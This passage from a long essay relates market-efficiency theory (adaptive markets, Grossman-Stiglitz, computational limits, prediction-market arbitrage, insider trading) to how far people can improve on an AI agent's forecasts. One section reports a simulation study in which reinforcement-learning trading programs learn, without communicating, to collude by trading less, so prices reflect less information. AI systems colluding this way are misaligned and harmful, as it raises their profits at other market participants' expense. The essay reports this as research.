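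Efficiency is a matter of degree. In *Adaptive Markets and the New World Order*, Lo (2012) compares it to the energy efficiency of an air conditioner, and says a market's efficiency depends on how well its traders are adapted to current conditions. A market that has existed for decades should be more efficient than a new one, but it can become less efficient if conditions change or different people start trading.

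This theory makes two predictions that the original hypothesis does not. First, the profits from a strategy can come back. As traders copy a strategy, its abnormal return shrinks and some of them stop using it, which allows the return to grow again. Lo says this happens within a few years among hedge funds. Second, the reward for taking risk changes with the mix of traders and can be negative for a while.

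As evidence for the second prediction, Lo compares the returns and volatility of American shares over five-year windows between 1926 and 2010. The correlation is about −0.6, so returns tended to be lower when volatility was higher. He attributes this to frightened investors selling their shares. But an efficient market could produce the same pattern. When shares become riskier, investors require a higher future return to hold them, so the price falls, which lowers returns in the meantime. The windows also overlap heavily, and only 17 separate ones fit into 85 years.

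### Measuring efficiency over time

Ito, Noda and Wada (2012), in *The Evolution of Stock Market Efficiency in the US*, studied American share returns from 1871 to 2012. Their model predicts each return from earlier ones, using weights that can drift over the years. They used the weights to calculate how far a surprise eventually moves the price. If the market is efficient and the required return is constant, a surprise rise of 1% has no further effect, so the total rise is 1%. If each rise leads to another a fifth as large, the total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on, or 1.25%.

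By this measure the market was efficient except during the New Deal era of the 1930s and three recessions, which began in 1873, 1902 and 1957. Efficiency rose and fell in cycles of 30 to 40 years, and the swings became smaller over time. The length of these cycles is uncertain because the 141-year sample covers only about four of them.

Other studies also find that predictability varies, but their results differ on when it is high. Kim, Shamsuddin and Lim (2011), in *Stock return predictability and the adaptive markets hypothesis*, examined the Dow Jones index from 1900 to 2009. Returns were highly predictable during economic and political crises, showed no significant predictability during market crashes, and were less predictable in bubbles than in normal times. *Financial Information Theory* (2025) measures how much information past returns contain about future ones, and finds a peak in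 the crisis of 2008–2009, which Ito and colleagues don't include in their four inefficient periods. The measure is based on mutual information and detects any kind of dependence, so it can rise just because large moves tend to follow large moves, which can happen in an efficient market.

These results support Lo only weakly. Conditions are always changing, so researchers can afterwards find a change to explain almost any rise or fall in predictability. A better test would be to specify in advance which changes should make a particular market less efficient. The joint hypothesis problem also remains, since required returns may change in a recession.

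Unpredictable returns don't prove that a market is efficient. Bhandari, Sahu and Parida (2026) point out in *The Network Adaptive Market Hypothesis* that a price made of pure noise, unrelated to the company's value, would look perfectly efficient on measures of return predictability.

### A market as an ecosystem

Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, simulated competition between three strategies. They treat the wealth invested in a strategy like the population of a species. Each simulated day works roughly as follows:

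1. A company pays a dividend. Dividends change at random, but a change in one direction makes another slightly more likely.
2. Each strategy divides its money between the company's stock and a safe bond. Value investors estimate the stock's worth from past dividends and buy when it looks cheap. Trend followers buy when the price has just risen. Noise traders act mostly at random, with a slight preference for buying cheaply.
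3. The price settles where the strategies together want exactly the available number of shares.
4. Each strategy's gain or loss changes how much it can invest the next day.

Value investors ignore the small pattern in the dividends, so trend followers can profit from its effect on the price. Each strategy's return depends on the wealth in all three. The table shows this near the point where their returns are equal. Each number is the rate at which the return of the strategy in that row changes as the strategy in that column gains a larger share of the wealth. For example, if the trend followers' share grows by one percentage point, their own return falls by about 0.19 points.

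| Return to | More noise traders | More value investors | More trend followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.9 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Value investors | +26.6 | −10.6 | +22.4 |
| Trend followers | +11.1 | +15.2 | −19.3 |

Every strategy earns less as it grows, because more money is exploiting the same errors. It earns more if another strategy grows too large, because that creates new errors to exploit. These relationships change when the market is away from the balance point. When value investors have 55% of the wealth, trend followers still gain from more value investors, but value investors lose from more trend followers, which ecologists would call a predator-prey relationship.

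All three strategies earn the same return, 2.05% a year, when noise traders have about 43% of the wealth, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%. That return is hardly more than the 2% from buying the stock and holding it. Scholl and colleagues loosely call this balance point the efficient equilibrium. But the correlation between one day's return and the next disappears only when trend followers have about 40% of the wealth, so the price can still contain a pattern when the strategies are equally profitable.

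On average, most starting points lead towards the balance point, but luck dominates individual runs. After 200 simulated years, the wealth shares were often more than 20% away from the balance point, because profits are a very noisy signal of skill. If one strategy's Sharpe ratio is higher than another's by d, it takes about (s/d)² years of returns to show this at s standard errors. An index of large American companies has a Sharpe ratio of about 0.5, so showing at two standard errors that a strategy with a ratio of 0.6 is better takes about (2/0.1)² = 400 years. Moving money towards recent winners more aggressively made little difference to how fast the wealth shares approached the balance point.

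An advantage of 2 would show up in one year, so selection by profit can remove large errors quickly and still leave small ones for centuries. But real traders may adapt much faster because, unlike the traders in this model, they invent strategies and think about why one should work.

The shifts in wealth also affect prices. In one 200-year run, they accounted for 79% of the variation in volatility and 33% of the variation in mispricing. The worst turbulence came when value investors had suddenly lost money while trend followers still had plenty. Farmer had already argued in *Market force, ecology and evolution* that a market in a changing environment never has enough time to become perfectly efficient.

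### Do accurate forecasters end up with the money?

Among the Kelly bettors described earlier, money moves towards whoever forecasts best. In *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result that doesn't require traders to follow the Kelly criterion. Lawrence Blume and David Easley extended it in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006).

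The theorem assumes that traders can bet on every possible event, are equally patient, and plan their spending and bets as well as possible given their own beliefs. It also assumes that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. Under these assumptions, a trader whose forecasts stay less accurate than another trader's eventually has almost nothing left to spend, however cautious or bold either of them is. This happens because traders bet so that they will have more money if the outcomes they consider likely occur, which leaves those who gave a low probability to what happened poor.

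Suppose an event happens 60% of the time. Ann puts its probability at 60% and Carl at 50%. If both are Kelly bettors, the logarithm of Ann's wealth relative to Carl's grows on average by

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020

per bet. If they start equally rich, Ann will typically have about seven times as much as Carl after 100 bets. But if Ann also spends 5% of her wealth each round and Carl only 2%, Carl gains ln(0.98/0.95), or about 0.031, from saving more. That outweighs Ann's better forecasts, and Carl eventually owns nearly everything.

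Blume and Easley show that selection can also fail when some bets are unavailable, such as bets against shares that nobody can borrow. A trader may then save more because of wrong beliefs, and so outlast a better forecaster. Even when the conditions for selection hold, the price can become only about as accurate as the best forecaster present, as with the Kelly bettors.

### The quant losses of August 2007

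Competition can lead many traders to adopt the same strategy and then fail together. In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to choose shares suffered unprecedented losses. These funds bought some shares and sold others short, which should have protected them from moves in the whole market.

In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), Amir Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it buys the shares that did worst the day before and sells short those that did best. The strategy lost almost 7% between Tuesday and Thursday, then gained nearly 6% on Friday. Many real funds had borrowed to enlarge their positions, which would have multiplied such losses.

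Khandani and Lo suggest that a large fund had to sell its positions quickly, perhaps because it needed cash after losses in another market. Its trades moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Some of those funds then reduced their own positions, which caused further losses, much as in Shleifer and Vishny's example of forced selling. Friday's rebound fits this explanation, since losses caused by lasting bad news about the companies would not have reversed in a day. The evidence is indirect, though, and Khandani and Lo present the explanation as a hypothesis.

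The simulated strategy had earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.13% in 2007, before trading costs. By the usual measure, competition had made the market more efficient. But competition had also left many funds holding similar positions, and no fund could detect that danger from its own past returns.

### When the traders are learning programs

Programs that learn to trade don't necessarily compete enough to remove pricing errors. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulate a market in which several programs have information about an asset's value. The programs use reinforcement learning: they try different trades and repeat the profitable ones. If they competed fully, each would trade heavily on its information and push the price towards the asset's value. Instead, without communicating, they learned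 to trade less and made larger profits than they would have under full competition. As a result, prices reflected less of the programs' information.

Dou and colleagues identify two ways this can happen. If there is little random trading, programs can detect from the price that one of them has traded too heavily. The others then trade heavily too, which makes the original move unprofitable. If there is a lot of random trading, the cause is a learning error. A program tries a heavy trade, loses money through bad luck and stops trying it, so it never learns that the trade is profitable on average. Programs that all learn in the same way share this mistake. These results come from simulations with simple algorithms, and in a real market an outsider might profit by making the trades the programs avoid.

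Joseph Simonian's *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (2026), a report for the CFA Institute, hypothesizes that when language models do much of the trading, prices reflect "the dominant algorithmic interpretation of information". Language models make it easy to search for patterns, but if a trader tests 10,000 useless signals at the usual 5% significance level, about 500 will look real. Traders with similar models may find the same false patterns and act on them together. Their purchases move prices in the expected direction, which seems to confirm the pattern.

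Simonian also argues that a model that reads text and one that reads price data will value the same share differently, and that the market is inefficient if the gap exceeds trading costs. But disagreement alone doesn't make a market inefficient, as Fama pointed out. For the market to be inefficient, one of the models would have to predict the error in the price itself. Simonian's report supports its hypothesis with simulated illustrations, not market data, so it describes a possible danger without showing how large it is.

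### One agent in a changing world

If efficiency depends on conditions, an agent may be efficient in some subjects and periods but not others. Suppose nobody can improve on an agent's forecasts of shipping times, and then a major canal closes. If the agent keeps relying on its old data, anyone who has heard the news can predict that shipments will take longer than it forecasts. In a market, traders who know about the canal would profit and gain influence, but the agent has to notice the change and work out its effects itself.

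An agent's past results may be too slow to show that its forecasts have become less accurate. If events to which it gives a 70% chance start happening only 65% of the time, it takes about 360 results to detect the difference at two standard errors. A more capable agent can't detect the change sooner by studying the same results harder, but it can reason from the cause of the change. The agent's own influence may also make its advice worse. Directions to a quiet road stop being good advice once thousands of drivers follow them, just as a trading strategy earns less when more money follows it.

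Defenders of the efficiency argument can reply that an agent doesn't have to keep up with the world as long as it learns faster than its observers, who face the same shortage of data. If the agent takes two days to correct its shipping forecasts after conditions change and the best human forecaster takes a week, the forecasts are wrong for two days, but nobody can say in which direction. If the human takes two days and the agent takes a week, people can improve on the agent's forecasts for five days.

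The reply is sound for an agent that keeps learning and gets the news as early as its observers do. A language model with parameters fixed after training doesn't fully meet this condition, because it learns of later events only from text that people or search tools give it. The agent must also be faster than its observers in every subject where it is supposed to be efficient. A dock worker may see the ships queuing before any report of the delay exists, even if the agent learns almost everything else sooner.

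Frequent updates can make an agent look efficient for a different reason. Simonian notes that developers may change a language model before investors have enough data to test a trading signal based on it. People who record an agent's errors have the same problem, since a new version may not share the old one's biases. They may be unable to predict the new version's errors even if it is no more accurate than the old one.

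## What information and computation cost

Keeping an estimate up to date takes research and computing. In a market, traders need some reward for doing this work, so prices can't reflect everything that research could discover. A single agent needs no such reward, but it still has to decide when further work is worth the resources it would use.

### Why somebody must be able to beat the market

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, describe an asset that will pay θ + ε. Any trader can learn θ in advance at a cost c, but nobody can learn ε. Traders who don't pay can still see the price. If informed traders learn that θ is high, they buy, which pushes the price up. The uninformed traders know this, so they take a high price as a sign that θ is high.

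If the price revealed θ exactly, every informed trader would do better to save c and read the price. But if nobody paid for the information, the price would reveal nothing, and as long as c isn't too high, somebody would gain by paying. Neither situation can last, so a market whose prices fully reveal costly information has no equilibrium.

The model avoids this paradox if the supply of the asset varies at random. When the price rises, uninformed traders then can't tell whether informed traders are buying or supply has fallen. This hides part of θ and leaves the informed traders a profit. More traders pay for information until the advantage of having it only just covers its cost. At that point,

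informativeness = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n.

Informativeness is the squared correlation between the price and θ. It is 1 if the price reveals θ completely and 0 if it reveals nothing. The number a measures how strongly traders dislike risk. The quality of the information, n, is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. The formula holds when some traders pay for information and others don't.

Suppose θ and ε each typically vary by $10, so n = 1. Suppose a = 0.001 per dollar, so a trader would pay about $5 to avoid betting $100 on a fair coin. If learning θ costs $50, then ac = 0.05 and informativeness is about 0.89. A trader who knows neither θ nor the price faces a variance of 200. Paying $50 for θ cuts this to 100, while reading the price cuts it to about 110 for free.

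| Cost of learning θ | Informativeness, n = 1 | Informativeness, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| $50 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| $200 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| $350 | 0 (nobody pays) | 0.75 |

The amount of noise in supply does not appear in the formula. More noise hides θ better, but it also makes knowing θ more profitable, so more traders pay to learn it, and the two effects cancel exactly. In this model, if the random swings in supply double, the share of informed traders also doubles and the price is as informative as before.

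Fama had listed free information among the conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for an efficient market. Grossman and Stiglitz reply that it is necessary for prices to reflect information fully. They wanted to redefine efficiency rather than abandon it, and in their model prices are still very informative when information is cheap. The exact formula depends on convenient assumptions, such as normal distributions and traders who are all equally averse to risk, and they had no general proof. The paradox itself requires only that traders can learn from prices, for free, what others paid to learn.

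### When a single agent should stop investigating

A single agent doesn't have this free-rider problem. Suppose a crop survey costs $2,000 and would be worth $5 to each of 1,000 people. None of them would buy it alone, but an agent that advises all of them would, because the survey is worth $5,000 to them together. The problem returns if rival companies' agents can copy the estimates that this agent publishes.

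The agent still shouldn't buy every survey. If a better one costs another $5,000 and would save its users only $3,000, the agent should do without it. Its estimate will then be less accurate, but only people who have the missing information can predict the error. They may have found that information by chance or had more reason to pay for it. A miller who could lose $1 million on a bad harvest would pay the extra $5,000 for the better survey and could then correct the agent's estimate.

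If an agent uses its resources sensibly, the gap between what it knows and what it could know will therefore be largest on questions that matter little to it or its users. Someone with an unusual interest in one of these questions is also most likely to know more than the agent here.

### Maymin's claim about P and NP

Using information can be expensive even when the information is free. In *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency*, Barucca and Morone (2025) call the expense of finding the right model of the market "optimization cost". They note that even a trader who knows the true probabilities may fail to find the best strategy. They hypothesize that cheap AI models will reduce this cost and make it harder for less sophisticated traders to profit.

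Philip Maymin (2010) argues in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* that the computation needed to search past prices grows so fast that real markets are probably inefficient. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. For example, a computer can easily check whether a given route visits every European capital within a week, but finding such a route may take far longer. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions are easy to check would also be easy to solve. Nobody has proved or disproved that P = NP, but most computer scientists believe it is false.

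The main argument has five steps:

1. A trading strategy looks at whether a share rose or fell in each of the last t periods, and decides whether to buy. If t = 3, there are eight possible patterns, and the strategy gives a decision for each.
2. For a single share, finding the best strategy is easy. An investor checks what followed each pattern in the past and buys after the profitable ones.
3. With many shares and a limited budget, the investor has to choose a set of purchases that fits the budget and earns more than some threshold. The threshold comes from a theory of required returns.
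4. This is the knapsack problem, in which someone must pack the most valuable items that fit into a bag. It is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP.
5. If P ≠ NP, investors will therefore be unable to check all the strategies once the price history is long enough, and profitable ones will remain.

Maymin also argues in the other direction, that an efficient market could solve any problem in NP. He translates a logical puzzle into stock orders. The condition "A or B or not C", for example, becomes an order to buy share A, buy share B or sell share C, where filling one part cancels the other two. He says that if some way of filling all the orders guarantees a profit, an efficient market should find it, and this would solve the puzzle. Exchanges did not offer such orders across different shares. The orders also don't prevent the market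 from buying B for one condition and selling B for another, although B can't be both true and false.

The main argument is flawed too, because NP-completeness depends on a problem's hardest cases, and most knapsack problems are manageable. With 1,000 possible purchases and a budget of $1 million in whole dollars, a standard method needs about a billion steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. Other methods quickly get within 1% of the highest possible profit. Maymin replies that approximations don't help much in finance, because even one overlooked strategy could be worth a lot. But if a method gets within 1% of the highest possible profit, the strategies it misses could add at most 1% of that profit. The reply is stronger for kinds of strategy that are harder to approximate.

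The argument also depends on which strategies count. If investors always look back the same number of days, the number of possible patterns stops growing, so Maymin assumes that they look back further as the price history gets longer. He suggests a twentieth of the history, which is 125 days for ten years of daily prices. There are 2¹²⁵ possible patterns of that length, but fewer than 2,500 can occur in the data, and hardly any will occur twice. A strategy that relies on a pattern seen once has no evidence behind it, so investors lose little by not checking it.

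One could also reply to Maymin that an efficient market only has to remove errors worth the cost of finding. He answers that graduate students and hobbyists will search without pay, because they enjoy it or hope to make a name for themselves. That is true, but computers and data still cost money, and volunteers can't search exponentially many strategies either.

Maymin points out that momentum strategies earned more as share data accumulated. The returns he cites from earlier research were −6.56% for 1927–1940, 3.65% for 1941–1965 and 5.10% for 1965–1989. Three periods are too few to show that more data caused the higher returns, and he presents them only as an illustration.

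### Efficient for whom?

Suppose prices contain a profitable pattern that would take all the computers on Earth, working together, a billion years to find. Maymin would call this market inefficient. But no investor can profit from the pattern, so the market is efficient relative to all of them.

*Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) starts from a similar difficulty but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It offers a proof that predicting whether a market will reach a given state is PSPACE-complete, at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably harder. It concludes that the market is efficient because the calculation is too large for traders to extract useful information from past prices in practice. *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) combines Maymin's result with a similar one about competition and concludes that no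 market can both reflect all information and drive prices down to the cost of production. That conclusion depends on Maymin's proof being sound.

*A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2009) defines efficiency relative to computational resources. A market is efficient for a given amount of time or memory if no strategy using only that amount can make a profit. The paper studies memory, measured by how many past returns a trader can take into account.

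In one of their examples, returns repeat the sequence −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 2. A trader who remembers two returns sees −1, 1 three times in each cycle. The next return is −1 twice and 2 once, so the trader bets on a fall all three times and is wrong once. A trader who remembers five returns can tell the three cases apart and is never wrong.

More memory can also let a trader profit where they otherwise couldn't. Suppose the returns on two days are each randomly 1 or −1, and the return on the third day is the first two multiplied together. The cycle then repeats with new random returns. A trader who remembers only the previous day's return can't predict the next one, but a trader who remembers the last two can multiply them and bet on the result, which wins every third day and breaks even on average on the others. Hasanhodzic and colleagues prove that, for every amount of memory, some market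 is efficient for traders with that much memory but not for traders who remember one more return.

In their model, a correct bet shrinks the return it predicted, and a wrong bet makes the actual return larger. In the seven-day example, the trader with a memory of two reduces six of the returns to zero but turns the 2 into a 3. Repeated trading can produce bubbles. They also prove that in some markets, a long-memory trader earns more after a short-memory trader has acted than was possible before. Because the traders take turns and the patterns are artificial, the model shows only that these effects are possible. But it suggests why a weak trader who corrects some errors may leave larger ones for a stronger trader.

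### Flaws that buyers cannot find

Computation can also give one person an advantage over another who has the same published facts. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) begins with the number 39,888,977. Multiplying the primes 7,019 and 5,683 gives this number, but finding the primes from the number is harder. For a 1,000-digit number made the same way, no known method can find the factors on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, but the person who made the number already knows them.

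They use this to design an absurd financial contract that contains a 1,000-digit number and pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of the number's factors. The seller, who knows the factors, can estimate the contract's value from an unemployment forecast, but a buyer who doesn't know them can't, even with the same forecast and the best computers on Wall Street.

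Arora and colleagues show that a similar problem could affect collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which bundle many loans and divide the payments from them. A magazine version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* describes a bank with 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million or nothing. The bank sells a claim to the first $80 million and keeps the rest. If defaults are independent and the default rate is 15% instead of 10%, the expected value of all the mortgages falls from $90 million to $85 million, but the expected value of the buyer's claim falls by less than $0.2 million. The buyer therefore needs to know much less about the mortgages than the bank does.

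This protection can fail if the bank sells many such products. Suppose the bank knows that certain classes of mortgage, the "lemons", will all default. If it assigns mortgages to products at random, the lemons are spread thinly and do little harm. But it can secretly put extra lemons into some products, which then fail much more often than buyers expect.

Buyers can see which mortgages are in which product, but they don't know which classes are lemons. To find out, they would have to search for a group of products that draws suspiciously often on the same few classes. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible set of classes, but with 1,000 classes and 100 lemons, there are about 10¹⁴⁰ sets. Computer scientists believe that no fast method can find a well-hidden group of products like this, though this is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

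Arora and colleagues measure the damage by the "lemon cost", which is how much more an asset must be worth to the buyer than to the seller before they will trade. As *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (2010) summarises the result, the lemon cost grows more slowly than the number of lemons if buyers have unlimited computing power, and faster if they don't. Arora and colleagues also describe products that sellers can't rig in this way, at least in their simple model. They do not show that any bank rigged its CDOs this way. In some versions of the model, buyers couldn't prove the rigging even after the mortgages had defaulted, so historical data may never settle the question.

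### Prices that have to fit together

Some contracts are hard to price because there are so many combinations of events. A race with 20 horses can finish in more than two million trillion orders. Suppose three contracts trade at 70 cents each. One pays $1 if horse A beats B, one if B beats C, and one if C beats A. At most two of these can pay out, so a trader who sells all three for $2.10 is sure to make at least 10 cents. A loop of three bets like this is easy to find, but Maymin cites a 2007 result by Yiling Chen and colleagues that finding riskless profits among such bets is NP-hard in general, which means at least as hard as every problem in NP.

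In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) looked for several kinds of arbitrage on Polymarket, a prediction market that records its trades on a blockchain. They studied markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025.

| Prices that should match | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" on one outcome, which should total $1 | $10.6 million |
| All possible outcomes in one market, which should also total $1 | $29.0 million |
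| Logically related outcomes in different markets | $0.1 million |

A market on who will win a state and a market on the margin of victory are an example of the last kind. The contracts on all Democratic margins should together cost as much as the contract on a Democratic win. To find related markets, Saguillo and colleagues had a language model compare 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 American elections. It marked 1,576 pairs as related, but after further checks only 13 met the researchers' definition.

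Traders made little profit from related markets, but this doesn't show that the computation needed to spot opportunities was what stopped them. Most of these opportunities arose when little money was available to trade against, and the typical maximum profit was around $100. The search could also have missed some, since it compared only markets with the same topic and closing date and kept at most five outcomes from each.

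The larger totals are doubtful too. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) recounted the same period and found only $291,424. It left out the first kind of arbitrage, because Polymarket shows "yes" and "no" as two views of the same list of orders. It counted the second kind only if there was evidence that a trader had completed the arbitrage, either by converting contracts within seconds of buying them or by collecting a full set within ten minutes. The earlier study had grouped trades made up to about an hour apart, and allowed for unlikely outcomes that the trader had not bought. The recount is about a hundredth of the comparable $29.0 million, and much of the difference comes from what each study counts as arbitrage.

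Gebele and colleagues also found that profitable mispricings on Polymarket were far more common when traders couldn't immediately convert one set of contracts into an equivalent one. In a race with three candidates, "no" on A plus "no" on B always pays the same as $1 plus "yes" on C. Polymarket lets traders exchange the first pair for the second immediately, but not the other way round. In April and May 2026, profitable mispricings appeared 36 times in the direction that traders could convert and 2,098 times in the other. Checking either direction takes the same simple arithmetic, so the difference has little to do with hard calculations. A likely reason is that traders who can't convert their contracts must lock up money until the event is decided. A single agent can bring two inconsistent probabilities into line without locking up anything, so this kind of error should be much easier for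 it to fix.

### More computing power than the observer

An agent can be efficient relative to people without solving intractable problems, as long as it does better than they can. Suppose it plans a route for 100,000 deliveries. A shorter route almost certainly exists, but an observer can't improve on the plan without finding one. The standard in logical induction is similar, because its prices are guaranteed to resist exploitation only by traders whose calculations are fast enough.

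Suppose somebody asks the agent how long the shortest possible route is, and it reports the length of the best route it has found. The answer will probably be too high and can't be too low, so an observer can predict the direction of the error. An efficient agent would subtract the amount by which its routes usually exceed the shortest one, which it could estimate from smaller problems that it can solve exactly.

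Computing power also helps only if the agent uses it. A system that answers in a second may overlook something that a person finds after a week's work, even if the system would have found it in a minute. Anyone who claims that an agent is efficient therefore needs to state how much computation it uses on each question, as Hasanhodzic and colleagues state how much a trader remembers.

An observer can sometimes know how an agent's estimates are wrong even when the agent has far more computing power. Suppose a person multiplies two random 500-digit primes, shows the agent the product and asks for the last digit of the smaller prime. If the agent can't find the factors, it can do no better than give about a 25% chance each to 1, 3, 7 and 9. The person knows the answer, so they know exactly how each probability is wrong. In one sense the agent has all the information it needs, because the product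 has only one pair of prime factors. The person has an advantage because they started with the primes and only had to multiply them, which is much easier than factoring the product.

A large quantum computer could remove this advantage by finding the factors quickly. Arora and colleagues say that quantum computers don't seem to help with detecting rigged CDOs, so a bank that hid lemons in its products might keep its advantage even over a buyer with one. Encryption also relies on problems that are easy to create and hard to solve, and could let people keep a message secret from an agent that is better than they are at everything else. But someone has to build such a problem around an answer they already have, and questions like the size of next year's wheat harvest don't arise that way.

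## Private information and what people still know better

Most private knowledge is more ordinary than a pair of secret primes. Company insiders' trading profits show that share prices don't already reflect what insiders know, contrary to the strong form of the efficient market hypothesis.

### Insiders beat the market

In 1970, Fama allowed two exceptions to the strong form. One was the specialists, dealers who managed trading in particular shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Only they could see all the unfilled limit orders (instructions to trade if the price reaches a certain level), and they apparently used this information to make money.

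The second exception was company insiders. Myron Scholes studied sales of large blocks of existing shares and found that the share price fell by 1% to 2% on average. The size of the block made no difference, so the price seemed to fall because somebody wanted to sell, rather than because too many shares were for sale. The price fell most when the seller was the company itself or one of its officers. Buyers generally didn't know who was selling, and officers had six days to report a sale, but the price had usually finished adjusting by then. Fama took this as evidence for the semi-strong form and against the strong form.

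He found no evidence that anyone else had such an advantage. He also pointed out that high returns alone don't show whether an investor has private facts or a better understanding of public ones. Similarly, when a person beats an AI system's forecast, the result alone doesn't show whether the person had private facts or understood the public ones better.

Later studies measured what insiders earn on trades they report to the authorities. In *Estimating the Returns to Insider Trading* (2003), Leslie Jeng, Andrew Metrick and Richard Zeckhauser found that shares bought by American insiders earned abnormal returns of more than 6% a year. Shares that insiders sold did not do significantly worse than expected, perhaps because executives often sell to raise cash or spread their risk. Insiders' trading cost other investors only about 10 cents on a $10,000 trade, because insiders account for so little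 of the market's trading.

*Decoding Inside Information* (2012), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Lukasz Pomorski, separates insiders who trade in the same month every year from those who trade at irregular times. The routine trades did not predict returns, but a portfolio based on the others earned an abnormal return of 0.82% a month, or about 10% a year. Insiders have to disclose their trades, so outsiders could have copied much of this strategy, and the result therefore also counts against the semi-strong form.

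Prediction markets give insiders new things to bet on. In January 2026, news outlets reported that a recently opened Polymarket account had made more than $400,000 by betting roughly $33,000 that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela. Much of the money was bet shortly before American forces captured him, when the contracts cost less than 10 cents per dollar of payout, implying a probability below 10%. The timing led many people to suspect that the account's owner knew about the raid in advance, though a lucky gambler could have made the same bet.

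### How trading reveals a secret

An insider's trades reveal some of what the insider knows. Albert Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) gives the standard model of this. In it, an insider knows what a share is worth, while other traders buy and sell at random. Dealers see only the total of all orders and set the price at the share's expected value given that total. They can't tell whether a large order comes from the insider, so they raise the price a little for every share that traders buy.

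Suppose dealers start at $100, the true value typically differs from that by $10, and random orders typically add up to 1,000 shares either way. In Kyle's solution, each share bought then raises the price by half a cent. If the share is really worth $110 and the insider buys x shares, the insider's average profit is

x × ($10 − $0.005x).

The insider's profit is largest at x = 1,000, where the price rises to $105 on average and the insider makes $5,000. Buying 2,000 shares would push the price to its true value of $110 and leave no profit. The insider therefore buys only enough to move the price halfway to the true value.

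If random trading doubles, each order has half the effect on the price, so the insider trades twice as much and the price reveals exactly as much information as before. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the two effects also cancel out.

With many rounds of trading, the insider spreads out the purchases. In the limit of continuous trading, the price reaches the true value just as the secret becomes public, and the insider makes twice as much on average as in a single round. So the strong form holds only at the end of the trading period.

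Real prices also move before an announcement. Fama cites a study by Ray Ball and Phillip Brown, who concluded that prices already reflected 85% to 90% of the information in annual earnings reports by the month of publication. Much of that information may have come from interim reports and industry news, so the figure doesn't measure how much insiders revealed.

### Why an insider may reveal nothing

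A trader large enough to set the price may be able to hide its private information completely. *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Insider Trading on the Stock Market* (Laffont and Maskin, 1990) studies a large insider who buys from many small shareholders. The shareholders dislike risk and the insider doesn't mind it, so both sides gain from trade even when the insider has no private information.

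A simplified example shows why the insider prefers secrecy. A share is worth $98 or $102 with equal probability, and only the insider knows which. The shareholders will sell for $8 less than they expect a share to be worth.

- **The price reveals the news.** It is $94 after good news and $90 after bad. At $94, the insider buys 1,000 shares and gains $8,000. But after good news the insider would like to pretend that the news was bad and pay $90, which would gain $12 a share. Shareholders can trust the low price only if the insider buys no more than 667 shares at it, because 667 × $12 is about $8,000. After bad news, the insider therefore gains only 667 × $8, or about $5,300. The average gain is about $6,700.
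- **The price hides the news.** It is always $92, and the insider always buys 1,000 shares. The gain is $10,000 after good news and $6,000 after bad, an average of $8,000.

The average price is $92 with or without secrecy. The insider does better with secrecy because there is no need to buy less to be believed. The shareholders also do better because they get rid of more risk.

The insider can hide the news only if it doesn't matter too much. If the share were worth $80 after bad news and $120 after good news, the insider would refuse to pay $92 after bad news, and refusing would reveal the secret. The model also has many possible outcomes, and Laffont and Maskin assume that a powerful insider can bring about their preferred one. They criticise Kyle for restricting his analysis to trades proportional to the insider's information.

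### What a person can know that an agent does not

The simplest way to beat an agent's estimate is to know something it hasn't observed. A café owner who has decided to close on Friday can predict Friday's sales better than an agent that doesn't know about the decision, and a farmer may have seen disease in one corner of a field that the agent has no data on. The agent can still be efficient relative to these people on the information they both have, just as a stock's price can reflect all public information, as the semi-strong form of the hypothesis requires, while insiders profit from private information.

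Telling the agent the fact can show which kind of advantage the person has. If the person can't improve on the agent's new forecast, the advantage was information. If they still can, they are better at working out what the fact implies. This test is hard to run with secrets, because the agent may have good reason to doubt what people tell it. The café owner knows whether the story about closing is true, but the agent may know only that such stories are true four times out of five.

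The advantage shrinks as the agent observes more. Suppose the café closes on 2% of Fridays. The owner skips the usual milk order 90% of the time when planning to close and 5% of the time otherwise. A missing order is then 18 times as likely if the café is going to close, so noticing one raises the agent's probability of a closure from 2% to 27%. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise it to 87%, even if no one had told the agent about the plan.

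An owner who wants to keep the plan secret can order the milk anyway, which is the café's version of the constant $92 price. This wastes some milk, so people will do it only when the secrecy is worth the waste. An owner who just wants to prove the agent wrong can wait for its forecast and then do the opposite.

### Doctors and the patient's chart

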